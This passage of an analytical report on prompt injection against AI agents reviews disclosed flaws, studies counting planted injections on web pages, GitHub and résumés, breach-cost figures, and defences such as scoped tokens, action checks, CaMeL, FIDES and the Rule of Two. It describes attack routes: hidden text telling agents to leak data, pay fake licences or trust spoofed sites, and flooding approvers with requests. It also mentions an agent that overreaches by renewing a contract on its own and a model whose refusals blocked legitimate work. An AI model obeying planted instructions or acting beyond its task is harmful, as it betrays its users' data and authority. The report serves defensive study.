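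### ServiceNow and a breach that needed no injection

Large companies use ServiceNow to run IT help desks and other internal services, and its AI agents can do some of that work. In January 2026 the security company AppOmni disclosed a flaw that would have let an outsider use those agents without prompt injection. The outsider would have needed only an employee's email address, and no password or other credential, according to *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026).

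The attacker's text arrived through the channel that connects outside chat services to ServiceNow's virtual agent. ServiceNow's software treated the attacker as the employee whose address they supplied, and the agents acted with that employee's permissions. If the employee was an administrator, the attacker could do anything an administrator could do through the agents.

ServiceNow's software did not authenticate the user and misidentified them. The model had no basis for refusing the request, because it appeared to come from someone authorized to make it. Delegated access did not help either, because it relied on the same mistaken identity.

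ServiceNow's CVE entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), classes the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which suggests that the company also saw a problem with how much the software was allowed to do. The flaw scored 9.3 for severity, the same as EchoLeak, which shows that an ordinary failure to check someone's identity can be rated as severe as prompt injection.

ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025, according to SC Media, and published the flaw about ten weeks later. It also sent the fix to partners and to customers who run the software themselves, who, unlike Microsoft's customers, had to install it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on 14 January, but this was only two days after publication and doesn't rule out any later exploitation of customers who were slow to update.

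### What six cases can and cannot establish

The table groups the cases by form of injection.

| Case | Form of injection | Access weakness | Demonstration or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Indirect, by email | Stranger's text and private data together, with a way for data to leave | Demonstration; no known exploitation |
| Cline release | Indirect, by GitHub issue | Shell access; storage shared with the release workflow; a token left active | Actual attack using the token; injection is the likely but unconfirmed source |
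| AgentForger, OpenAI Workspace Agents | Forged request, then instructions by email | New agent inherited the employee's app permissions and skipped approvals | Demonstration |
| Claude for Chrome | Disputed; a forged click started a legitimate prompt | No check that the user had clicked; approval optional | Demonstration; unpatched on 14 July 2026 |
| Tenable's booking agent | Direct, by chat | Access to all customers' records; no separate limit on price changes | Demonstration with invented data |
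| ServiceNow (CVE-2025-12420) | None | Failure to verify identity; unnecessary privileges | Demonstration; no known exploitation by 14 January 2026 |

One well-documented case can disprove a general claim. EchoLeak shows that an assistant can leak data without exceeding its user's permissions. The Cline case shows that an agent with nominally narrow permissions may still be able to gain much more valuable ones. The ServiceNow flaw shows that an agent can be unsafe even if its model is immune to prompt injection.

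The cases can't show how common such attacks are, or how often researchers find these flaws before attackers use them. Five of the six were demonstrations, which are more likely to be disclosed than real attacks. Security companies look for flaws in well-known products and have commercial reasons to publicise what they find. A thief who copied files through an assistant would keep quiet about it, and the victim might never know.

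Direct injection is probably under-represented for a different reason. The CVE list mainly covers flaws in products that many people use. If a company sets up its own agent badly and an employee uses it to read the payroll folder, there is no product flaw to list and no vendor to issue an advisory. The company would probably deal with the employee privately.

Response times also varied too much for six cases to support an average. OpenAI fixed AgentForger in four days. Cline left a report unanswered for 39 days. Once the flaw was public, it removed the vulnerable workflows in half an hour but missed the critical token. Claude for Chrome still had its flaw 54 days after Manifold reported it, although by then Anthropic had reduced what an attacker could do with it.

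Looking only at flaws that vendors have fixed creates a subtler bias. A vendor can add a missing identity check or revoke a token, but it can't patch a model to reliably ignore untrusted instructions. The fixed cases will therefore tend to be ones where something outside the model was also wrong. They are good evidence that weak access control matters, but they would make it look like the main cause even if many other attacks succeeded against agents with sensible permissions.

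## How much real abuse has been observed?

Disclosed flaws show what attackers could do. Several research teams have looked for what people actually try outside research demonstrations, in material placed by real third parties. Reports of their findings often fail to distinguish between planted text, text that reached a model, attacks that worked, and losses.

Suppose someone hides an instruction on a web page telling any AI that reads it to send them confidential prices. The planted text is there whether or not an AI ever visits. It reaches a model if a company's AI assistant opens the page while researching a supplier. The attack works if the assistant sends the prices, and the company suffers a loss if a rival undercuts it or it has to pay for an investigation. Anyone with a web crawler can count planted text, but counting the later stages requires records from the application or its owner,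 and few companies publish those.

### Planted text on the web

For its April 2026 post, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, for well-known injection phrases. Most matches were false alarms, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google therefore had its Gemini model assess the intent of each match and whether it looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. They found mostly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and similar low-level interference. A small number of pages contained instructions meant to steal data or delete a user's files. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

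The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no count with this percentage, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33, which chance alone could explain, or from 25,000 to 33,000. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google has seen injections on social media and is saving them for a separate study. Common Crawl doesn't include private email either, so a scan like this could not find a message like the one used in EchoLeak.

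*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) includes the kind of base count that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. The injections came from only 285 websites. The sites' own operators had placed about 80% of them, and less than 2% came from visitors' comments.

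Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. The most common wording was a request for AI readers to return random numbers. Thousands of injections were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, or to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and 9 of those were aimed only at a system prompt. This evidence suggests that most injections on the web are part of a dispute between site owners and the companies that scrape their pages.

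Many of the injections found on web pages are also old. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. A scan therefore counts injections that have accumulated over time, which makes a month's new activity hard to see. It can also miss many injections, including those with unusual wording, those in other languages, and those that sites show only to AI agents.

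Three security companies have published examples instead of overall counts. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, lists 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing injections on real pages. That figure doesn't show how many pages use them. The main example is a scam page selling "military glasses", with hidden text telling an AI advertisement checker to approve it. A heading calls this the first real-world "AI Ad Review Bypass", but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working checker. It also had little information about which injections succeed, so it graded severity by what the attacker wanted, and even a clumsy instruction to destroy data counts as critical.

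Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching live sites for four phrases. One page contains instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Sewani gives no evidence that an agent obeyed any of the pages' instructions. Some of the labels also make the examples sound more serious than they are. Sewani classes one site's hidden text as a denial-of-service attack because it told AI systems to refuse questions about the page and write a poem about corn. Google would probably have classed it as a prank or an attempt to deter AI agents.

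Sewani sees the reuse of wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. But Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, including the requests for random numbers, so people evidently copy harmless wording too. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint findings and reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

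The two sites in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* look more like deliberate crime. One posed as documentation for a programming package and told AI coding agents they needed to buy a $3 licence. Its operator had ten code repositories leading to similar sites. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI readers to treat it as the genuine address.

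Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler all sell protection against such pages, and each promotes it in the same article as its findings. This is a reason to be careful with their choice of examples and with words such as "weaponized", which both Unit 42 and Sewani use. But all three companies name sites that others can check, so their interest in selling protection is no reason to doubt that the pages exist.

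### Planted text on GitHub

Agents with valuable permissions regularly read strangers' text on GitHub, as Cline's did. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to code) from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives in full. It found 2,281 pieces addressed to AI. Two-thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

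Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, and eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, such as approval of an issue. The other 16 tried to use the agent for the attacker's own purposes, and 11 of those came from one account that tried to get agents to promote its repositories. Some attackers had prepared carefully. Nine attacks named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, and 19 targeted projects run by six prominent technology companies.

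It isn't clear how many of these people were criminals. Six of the attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that a flaw exists. Nakibly and Babo still count these six, because such a service could receive real secrets and the victim couldn't tell a researcher from a criminal.

Between June and September 2026, hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled, from 7.0 to 15.4 pieces for every million issues and pull requests that people opened. There were 15 attacks in June, including 11 from one account, then 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. Most of the growth in hidden text came from projects coordinating their own agents, so a rising count of text aimed at AI systems doesn't by itself show that attacks are increasing.

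The study also shows that automated counts can be badly wrong. Excluding text that came from project templates, an AI classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks. Human reviewers agreed with 32 of those labels and found another 11 attacks that the classifier had put in a different category. Without the review, the published number of attacks would have been more than 20 times too high.

Nakibly and Babo work for Radware, a security company that may have an interest in a high count, but the count they reported was low. Their figure is a minimum because they counted only hidden text. It excludes instructions in an issue's visible title, the route described in Cline's post-mortem. On 10 November, agents could still read 34 of the 43 planted attacks, some of them in issues that the maintainers had closed.

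### Text that reached a model

Hidden text in a résumé submitted to a hiring system is more likely to reach a model than hidden text on an obscure web page. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés collected by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence screening.

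More than 90% of that hidden text was material such as lists of skills, with no instruction to the software, so fewer than about one résumé in 1,000 contained a hidden instruction. Zhang and colleagues count both kinds of hidden text as prompt injection, but a hidden list of skills could just as easily have been meant for older software that matches keywords. Part of their collection covers six and a half years, so some of the résumés probably predate screening by language models. The share of résumés with hidden text peaked in 2024 and has since fallen slightly, but the number has kept growing because people submit more applications. The study did not measure whether hidden text helps applicants get interviews.

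Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* draws on prompts that the security company Check Point observed through its own product. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, and approached 1% of all observed prompts in May. Check Point Research suggests that the rise reflects more indirect injection, because long prompts are more typical of attacks carried in documents or aimed at agents. This is an inference from prompt length, and a user can also carry out a direct attack with a long prompt by pasting a jailbreak into a chat window.

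Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026) drops the qualification in the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". Three months is a short period, and a change in the detector or the mix of customers could also produce a jump. The experience on GitHub is another reason to be cautious about unreviewed detections.

In the same report, the share of "high-risk prompts" doubled from 2% to 4% in a year. These are prompts that risk exposing a company's sensitive data, usually because its own staff typed it in, so the figure doesn't measure prompt injection.

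Surveys can capture attacks that are never made public, but they depend on what respondents noticed and how they understood the question. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific between March and May 2025. Of these, 32% said their organisation had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous 12 months. Separately, 29% reported attacks on the infrastructure around such applications.

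With 302 answers, the 32% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The wording is a bigger problem. An organisation can "experience" an attack that fails, so the answers show at most that someone noticed hostile text reaching an application. They also don't separate direct from indirect injection. Gartner's example describes attackers writing prompts that make a chatbot produce biased or malicious output, which suggests that many respondents had direct attacks or jailbreaks in mind. The survey period also ended before EchoLeak became public, when fewer companies had agents that could act. The result supports the claim that about a third of these security leaders knew of an attempt, but not that a third of companies had suffered a breach.

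### Attacks that worked

None of the web or GitHub studies found a real agent carrying out a malicious instruction. Nakibly and Babo did see an agent follow a harmless one. A software project had hidden text in its pull request form asking any AI agent that filled it in to name its tool and model, and an agent did so. This was not a breach, because the project was entitled to ask. Among the disclosed cases, the Cline release comes closest to a successful attack, but the role of injection in it is unconfirmed.

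To find out whether planted text could work, researchers have copied it into test environments.

| Test | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Summarise web pages containing 100 real injections, each in four formats | 13 | Model followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%) |
| Nakibly and Babo | Act as the targeted GitHub agent in the 43 real attacks | 5 | Model complied in 8 of 215 runs (3.7%) |
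| Zscaler, false licence | Help with coding, using a browser and a payment tool | 26 | 4 models paid |
| Zscaler, false DeBank site | Decide which addresses to trust | 26 | 2 models accepted the false site |

The averages combine very different results. In the GitHub test, all eight successful attacks were against GPT-5.6 Luna, seven of them in agents that sort incoming issues. Companies tend to choose small, fast models like Luna for that work because the agent runs on every new issue. The other four models never complied, but caution also kept legitimate work from getting done. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 runs.

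The form in which a model receives a page also matters. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections succeeded most often, 3.9% of the time, when software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the code that would have shown that a passage was hidden. Rates were lower when models received the page's full code, but this was partly because the page was too long for some models to process.

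Context made a similar difference in Zscaler's DeBank test. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the false site under one set of conditions, but no model did when it could also see the genuine site. For the licence scam, Zscaler gave its agent no spending limit to measure the greatest possible exposure. Zscaler describes its results as "measurable real-world impact", but all the payments were in a sandbox with no real money.

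These tests show that some planted text can work on some current or recent models, but not how often real agents encounter such text. A real application may also have safeguards that the tests left out, or it may run an older, weaker model.

### Losses

Zscaler looked for signs that the licence scam had made money. The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the scam requested, so they may have come from earlier schemes. Even a payment of the right size could have come from a person, because the site showed human visitors the same payment options.

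The most detailed loss figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). For this yearly study, the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, examined 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach. The average breach cost $4.99 million. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), an article about the findings, reports an average of $5.89 million for incidents involving prompt injection.

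That average is based on a small sample. About 120 organisations, roughly one in five, reported a breach involving an attack on their AI models or applications, and prompt injection was only one of several types of attack. IBM's article doesn't give the number of prompt injection incidents or separate direct from indirect injection. The higher cost also doesn't show that injection makes a breach more expensive, since the companies that run such applications may be larger or hold more valuable data. The same study found a 56% increase in "AI-driven attacks", but these are attacks in which criminals use AI, such as deepfakes, not attacks that trick a company's own model.

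IBM's finding about access control has attracted more attention. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. That figure needs to be compared with the rate across the whole study. Only 40% of all the organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data, so poor control was common even among those whose breach had nothing to do with AI.

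The gap between the two figures still suggests a connection between missing access controls and AI-related breaches. If both questions measured the same thing, about 31% of the organisations without controls would have had an AI-related breach, compared with about 4% of those that had controls. But the questions probably differ, because a company can use access controls without having "proper" ones. A company that has just had a breach is also likely to conclude that its controls weren't proper. And the sample includes only organisations that had some kind of breach, so it can't show how much access controls reduce the risk of one.

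The 2025 edition gave similar results. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that 13% of organisations had an AI-related breach that year, and according to IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), 97% of those lacked proper controls. The fall from 97% to 92% is too small to read as progress, because it compares about 80 organisations with about 120. The rise from 13% to about 20% is larger, but it measures the share of breaches that involved AI. Companies have also been adding AI applications, so attackers have more of them to breach.

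IBM sells security products for data and identities, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the study as one that security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget". Yet IBM reports that many of the AI-related breaches began with familiar security problems, namely compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications or badly configured cloud services. An attacker who gets in that way may not need to inject a prompt, so the 92% can't be read as the share of prompt injections that better access control would have stopped.

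## Which access measures limit the damage, and at what cost?

Some access control measures do almost nothing against one of the two forms of injection, and none makes a model less likely to follow an injected instruction. The table shows what each measure could do for an application like the office assistant.

| Measure | Against direct injection | Against indirect injection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
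| Separate identity for each agent | Records which user made the request | Records which agent acted, and on which task | Keeping a register of agents and their owners |
| Delegated, short-lived tokens | Remove the user's gain in access | Shorten the time a stolen token works | Renewing tokens during long jobs |
| Permissions set per task | Add little to delegated access | Shrink what an outsider can reach | Defining the limits of each task |
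| Check at the moment of action | Enforces limits such as a maximum refund | Enforces the same limits | Writing the rules; some legitimate work stops |
| Retrieval that respects permissions | Keeps restricted passages from the user | Confines searches to the user's own documents | Keeping the index up to date |
| Limits on outbound channels | Do almost nothing | Close routes for stolen data | Some legitimate pages and recipients become unreachable |
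| Human approval | Fails if the hostile user is the approver | Works if the approver notices | Interruptions and fatigue |

### Identities and tokens

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) recommends giving each agent an identity separate from its user's. If the log records the employee, the agent and the task, an investigator could see that the agent opened a folder of contracts when it was supposed to be summarising mail. An administrator can also suspend the agent without locking out the employee.

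A separate identity doesn't block anything by itself, and common login standards don't suit agents well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, either a person or a machine. But an agent is a machine that acts for a person, and sometimes for another agent.

In OpenAI's scheme, the employee's request creates a task token tied to both the employee and the running agent. Software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each limited to a particular resource and action, and keeps them out of the model's input. A stolen credential therefore gives access to less, and for less time. Stopping an agent does not necessarily cancel its authority, because a token already issued to another service may keep working after the task ends.

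A company can also bind a token to a cryptographic key, so that every request must carry a fresh proof made with that key, which a thief who copies only the token can't produce. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested this on eight prepared cases, including a stolen token, a reused proof and an attempt to exceed the permitted action, and the software handled all eight correctly. Binding protects only against theft, because a hijacked agent's own software will make the proof.

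### Permissions that nobody can know in advance

In those tests, the researchers wrote each task's permissions by hand. A company whose staff make thousands of different requests needs software to set permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), like Mellafe Zuvic, keeps the choice of permissions outside the agent, and leaves it to the software that coordinates tasks and issues credentials.

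Some limits, however, depend on what the assistant reads. If an employee asks it to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the payee's name may appear only in that email. Permission to pay anyone would be far too broad, but without permission to make payments the assistant can't do the job.

*Trident* (2026) addresses this with policy templates. Before the agent reads anything, a template fixes the form of a permission, such as one payment to a vendor already on file, and leaves the details blank. When the task starts, the agent can't pay anyone. A model selects templates from a library and may tighten them, for example by lowering the maximum to the $2,500 that the employee mentioned, but it can't write a new template or loosen an existing one. A malicious invoice might still steer the payment to the wrong vendor on file, but not to anyone else. The company has to write the library first,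 and any task that no template covers will fail.

Temporary permissions are also inconvenient for recurring work. The Frontier Model Forum describes "adaptive least privilege" as promising but unresolved. Under this approach, an agent gets a permission when a task requires it and loses it immediately afterwards. An assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox every day would need the same permissions again each time.

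### Checking the action itself

An agent with permission to pay vendors can still make a payment that isn't part of its task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor may be approved and the price within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. A filter looking for hostile text would find nothing, because no attacker is involved.

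OpenAI recommends that software outside the model check each consequential action against the assigned task, and that companies put limits as close as possible to the system they protect. For instance, a payment system should enforce its own spending limit. This is the most useful measure against hostile customers like the one Tenable's researchers played.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, 2026) compared checks outside the model with defences in the prompt, using 13 tasks and 12 tools. In a simulation, a persistent attacker eventually defeated every combination of guardrails, while a check tied to the task allowed no severe actions. The guardrail result largely follows from the simulation's assumption that guardrails weaken under repeated attack. The check still let through some lesser harm, 0.69 on a ten-point scale, which fell by 62% when a person reviewed actions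 that untrusted data had influenced.

### Searches and outbound channels

For retrieval to enforce permissions, the index has to store who may read each passage, and the software has to remove forbidden passages before they reach the model. An employee who asks about salaries then gets only information they could have opened themselves. The index also has to be updated when file permissions change, or the search will keep showing a file for days after its owner has restricted it. Even a perfect index doesn't prevent attacks like EchoLeak, in which an outsider sought documents that the user was allowed to read.

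Restricting an agent's outbound channels makes it harder for an attacker to steal data. The Frontier Model Forum describes a measure that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. To carry data out in a web address, an attacker needs one made up for the purpose, which no public index will contain. But the agent also can't automatically open a new page or a private link that the employee wants it to read. A company can similarly limit email to approved recipients, but this wouldn't stop the agent from including a confidential price in a reply to an approved customer.

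### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

None of these measures distinguishes permitted actions that came from the employee's request from those that came from a stranger's email. Several research designs are meant to do so by tracking where each piece of data came from.

Most of these designs build on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and selects which tools to use but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this pattern into a working system.

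1. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable that the privileged model can't read.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the interpreter stores in another variable.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the call against a policy and allows or refuses it.

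*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that every value carries a tag recording its sources and who may read it. The policy check in the last step uses these tags. For example, a policy could block private data from being sent to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only follow a plan derived from the user's request and other trusted information. An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that emails the notes to a stranger. If the plan has branches, such as "if the notes mention a deadline, add it to the calendar", the notes can determine which branch the agent takes, but they can't create a new one.

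CaMeL can't carry out an open-ended to-do list from a shared file, because it has to write the plan before it reads the list.

### How FIDES labels data

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It gives all data two labels. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists its permitted readers. When the agent combines *x* and *y* to produce *z*, the labels combine too:

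integrity(*z*) = trusted, only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both documents.

Software then applies two rules to tool calls. The first lets the agent take a consequential action only if the decision and the details it depends on are trusted. The second lets the agent send data only to people listed as readers of that data. Depending on the tool, a company can require a call to meet both rules or accept a call that meets either one.

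FIDES normally hides untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, but its planner can open one. The planner's whole context then becomes untrusted, and the first rule blocks any further consequential actions. If a stranger emails to ask for the sales figures, the assistant can read the request, but both rules then block it from sending the figures to the stranger.

A middle course is to let the planner query a quarantined model that can return only a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" or "no" to whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it. The email's sender can still cause a false "yes" and get an unwanted meeting into the calendar.

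Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means confidential data can't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to have it. This property doesn't cover what an observer might infer from the order in which the agent uses its tools.

In tests on AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. When FIDES hid untrusted text but made no policy checks, 21 succeeded. When it also made the checks, none did.

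### What the guarantees assume

These proofs assume that the labels and policies are correct and that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes direct injection, jailbreaks and malicious tool descriptions from its scope. A stranger's MCP server can therefore put an instruction in a tool description, and these designs will treat it as trusted. They also treat a hostile employee's request as trusted, so only ordinary access control limits what that request can achieve.

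*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even an honest user's message may not be safe, because someone could have tricked the user into entering it, for example by getting them to unknowingly copy text from a website and paste it into a chat. The paper proposes screening the first message for suspicious phrases and links, which brings back the kind of filter that CaMeL was meant to make unnecessary. It also points out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's answer, so a false summary could still reach the user.

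Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL for agents that work by looking at a screen and found that a web page could still make them take the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice redirected the agent to another site. The agent was still following its plan, which included dismissing cookie notices. Policies are hard to write for these agents because the same action, a click, might close a window or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks on what the agent saw, and attacks got past both.

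The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the applicant database stayed safely in a variable until the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. In their remedy, multi-CaMeL, agents pass instructions and data through separate channels and keep the tags attached.

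On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 12.9% is an average over five very different models. The rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model, but 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5, so the newest models had little to gain from either defense on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than GPT-5.5's resistance, since every leading model has sometimes failed against attackers who adapt.

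### How many tasks are lost

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent running under the same policy checks. Without checks, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across AgentDojo's four environments, compared with 50% for FIDES with checks. The policy was meant to block many of the tasks that FIDES failed. Several banking tasks, for example, required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

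Access measures reduce task completion less when the model is better. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an early reasoning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same tendency on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, where CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point.

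The losses are greater for agents that operate a computer. Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded, so in practice someone would have to identify the successful one. On the first attempt, the rate was 28%. Planning is harder here because the program has to be written in advance to handle whatever might appear on the screen. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

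Security also takes time and computing power. The computer-using version of CaMeL processed 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The FIDES version processed 29.6 times as many, because it consulted the planning model again at every step. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters.

Other 2026 designs try to track data more precisely so that they block fewer legitimate actions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two of them. NeuroTaint follows untrusted data through both models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry checks whether that data has influenced the sensitive details of a tool call.

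### Human approval and its limits

Many products ask the user to approve risky actions. In one code editor, for instance, GitHub's Copilot Chat can read files without approval but needs it for other tool calls. People who see such requests all day tend to stop reading them. The Frontier Model Forum worries that approval requests create only an illusion of oversight when users click through them.

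Kolluri and colleagues argue that data tracking should get credit for reducing these approval requests. Earlier studies reported that it reduced completed tasks by up to 30%, but they compared a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that could act without approval. If the unprotected agent has to ask before every consequential action, as many real agents do, it can finish few tasks alone. Their design, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planner which policies apply, so the planner can avoid steps that would need approval. The table gives results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

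| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

The argument holds for a company that would otherwise require approvals. For a company that lets its agents act freely, data tracking would still mean fewer completed tasks, though the company would give up a safeguard by going without it.

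Prudentia can also handle the to-do list that defeats CaMeL. It asks the user to endorse the document once and then treats it as trusted, so a list of ten jobs needs one decision instead of ten. That single decision is riskier, because if the user misses a hidden line, it gets the same authority as the rest of the document. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch injected actions, so their results measure how often the agent interrupts the user, but not how well the user judges what to approve.

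An attacker may also try to wear the approver down with a flood of requests. In Aljumaily's simulation, this defeated human approval that had no outside check, unless software capped the number of requests. OpenAI recommends showing the approver the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Clear requests make approval more useful against outsiders, but in direct injection the user is the attacker, so someone else has to approve.

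### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: exposure to untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. Meta offers the rule as a guide until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

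Meta suggests three ways for an email assistant to comply. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send messages only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. It may also change configuration during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

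The company Evoke Security (2025) objects that these restrictions make an agent less useful, and that requiring approval shifts the burden to users, who are known to fail at it. Meta partly agrees and expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that run in the background with no user available to give approval.

Another objection is that an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram, which labels every combination of two as "Safe". In its text, however, Meta says only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of injection, and lists excessive privileges and misinformation in an agent's answer among the problems it doesn't solve. An assistant that reads all the employee's mail but can't send any complies with the rule, and could still give the employee a stranger's false bank details.

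The rule also doesn't account for the extent of an assistant's access. An assistant that can read 12 private files counts the same as one that can read 40,000. Meta therefore describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

In one of Meta's examples, a public travel assistant asks for human confirmation before it makes a reservation. If the customer gives that confirmation, it protects them from a hostile web page but doesn't protect the business from direct injection by the customer. Tenable's researchers, for example, would have confirmed a trip for $0.

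### Securing actions or filtering prompts

*Beyond the Prompt* (Mogilevsky, 2026) summarises a February 2026 Gartner research note titled "The Future of AI Security Is in Securing Agent Actions, Not Prompts". The summary was written for Astrix, a company that sells access controls for agents and that the note cites as an example. According to this summary, Gartner argues that prompt filters were designed for chatbots and judge each text separately, so they can't detect an agent misusing its tools over several steps. Gartner recommends that companies first find out which agents they have and what those agents can access, then authorise actions as they happen.

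In June, Gartner (2026) advised security leaders to counter prompt injection by filtering inputs, setting strong system prompts, monitoring for abnormal behaviour and testing their applications. It also recommended access control, but for a separate threat, the compromise of AI applications.

The two pieces of advice are compatible, because the February note accepts prompt filters for applications that can't act. But the June advice on prompt injection doesn't mention permissions, which determine how much an agent can do after a filter fails. Uppala's tests with forbidden tools showed that strong system prompts are a poor substitute for permissions.

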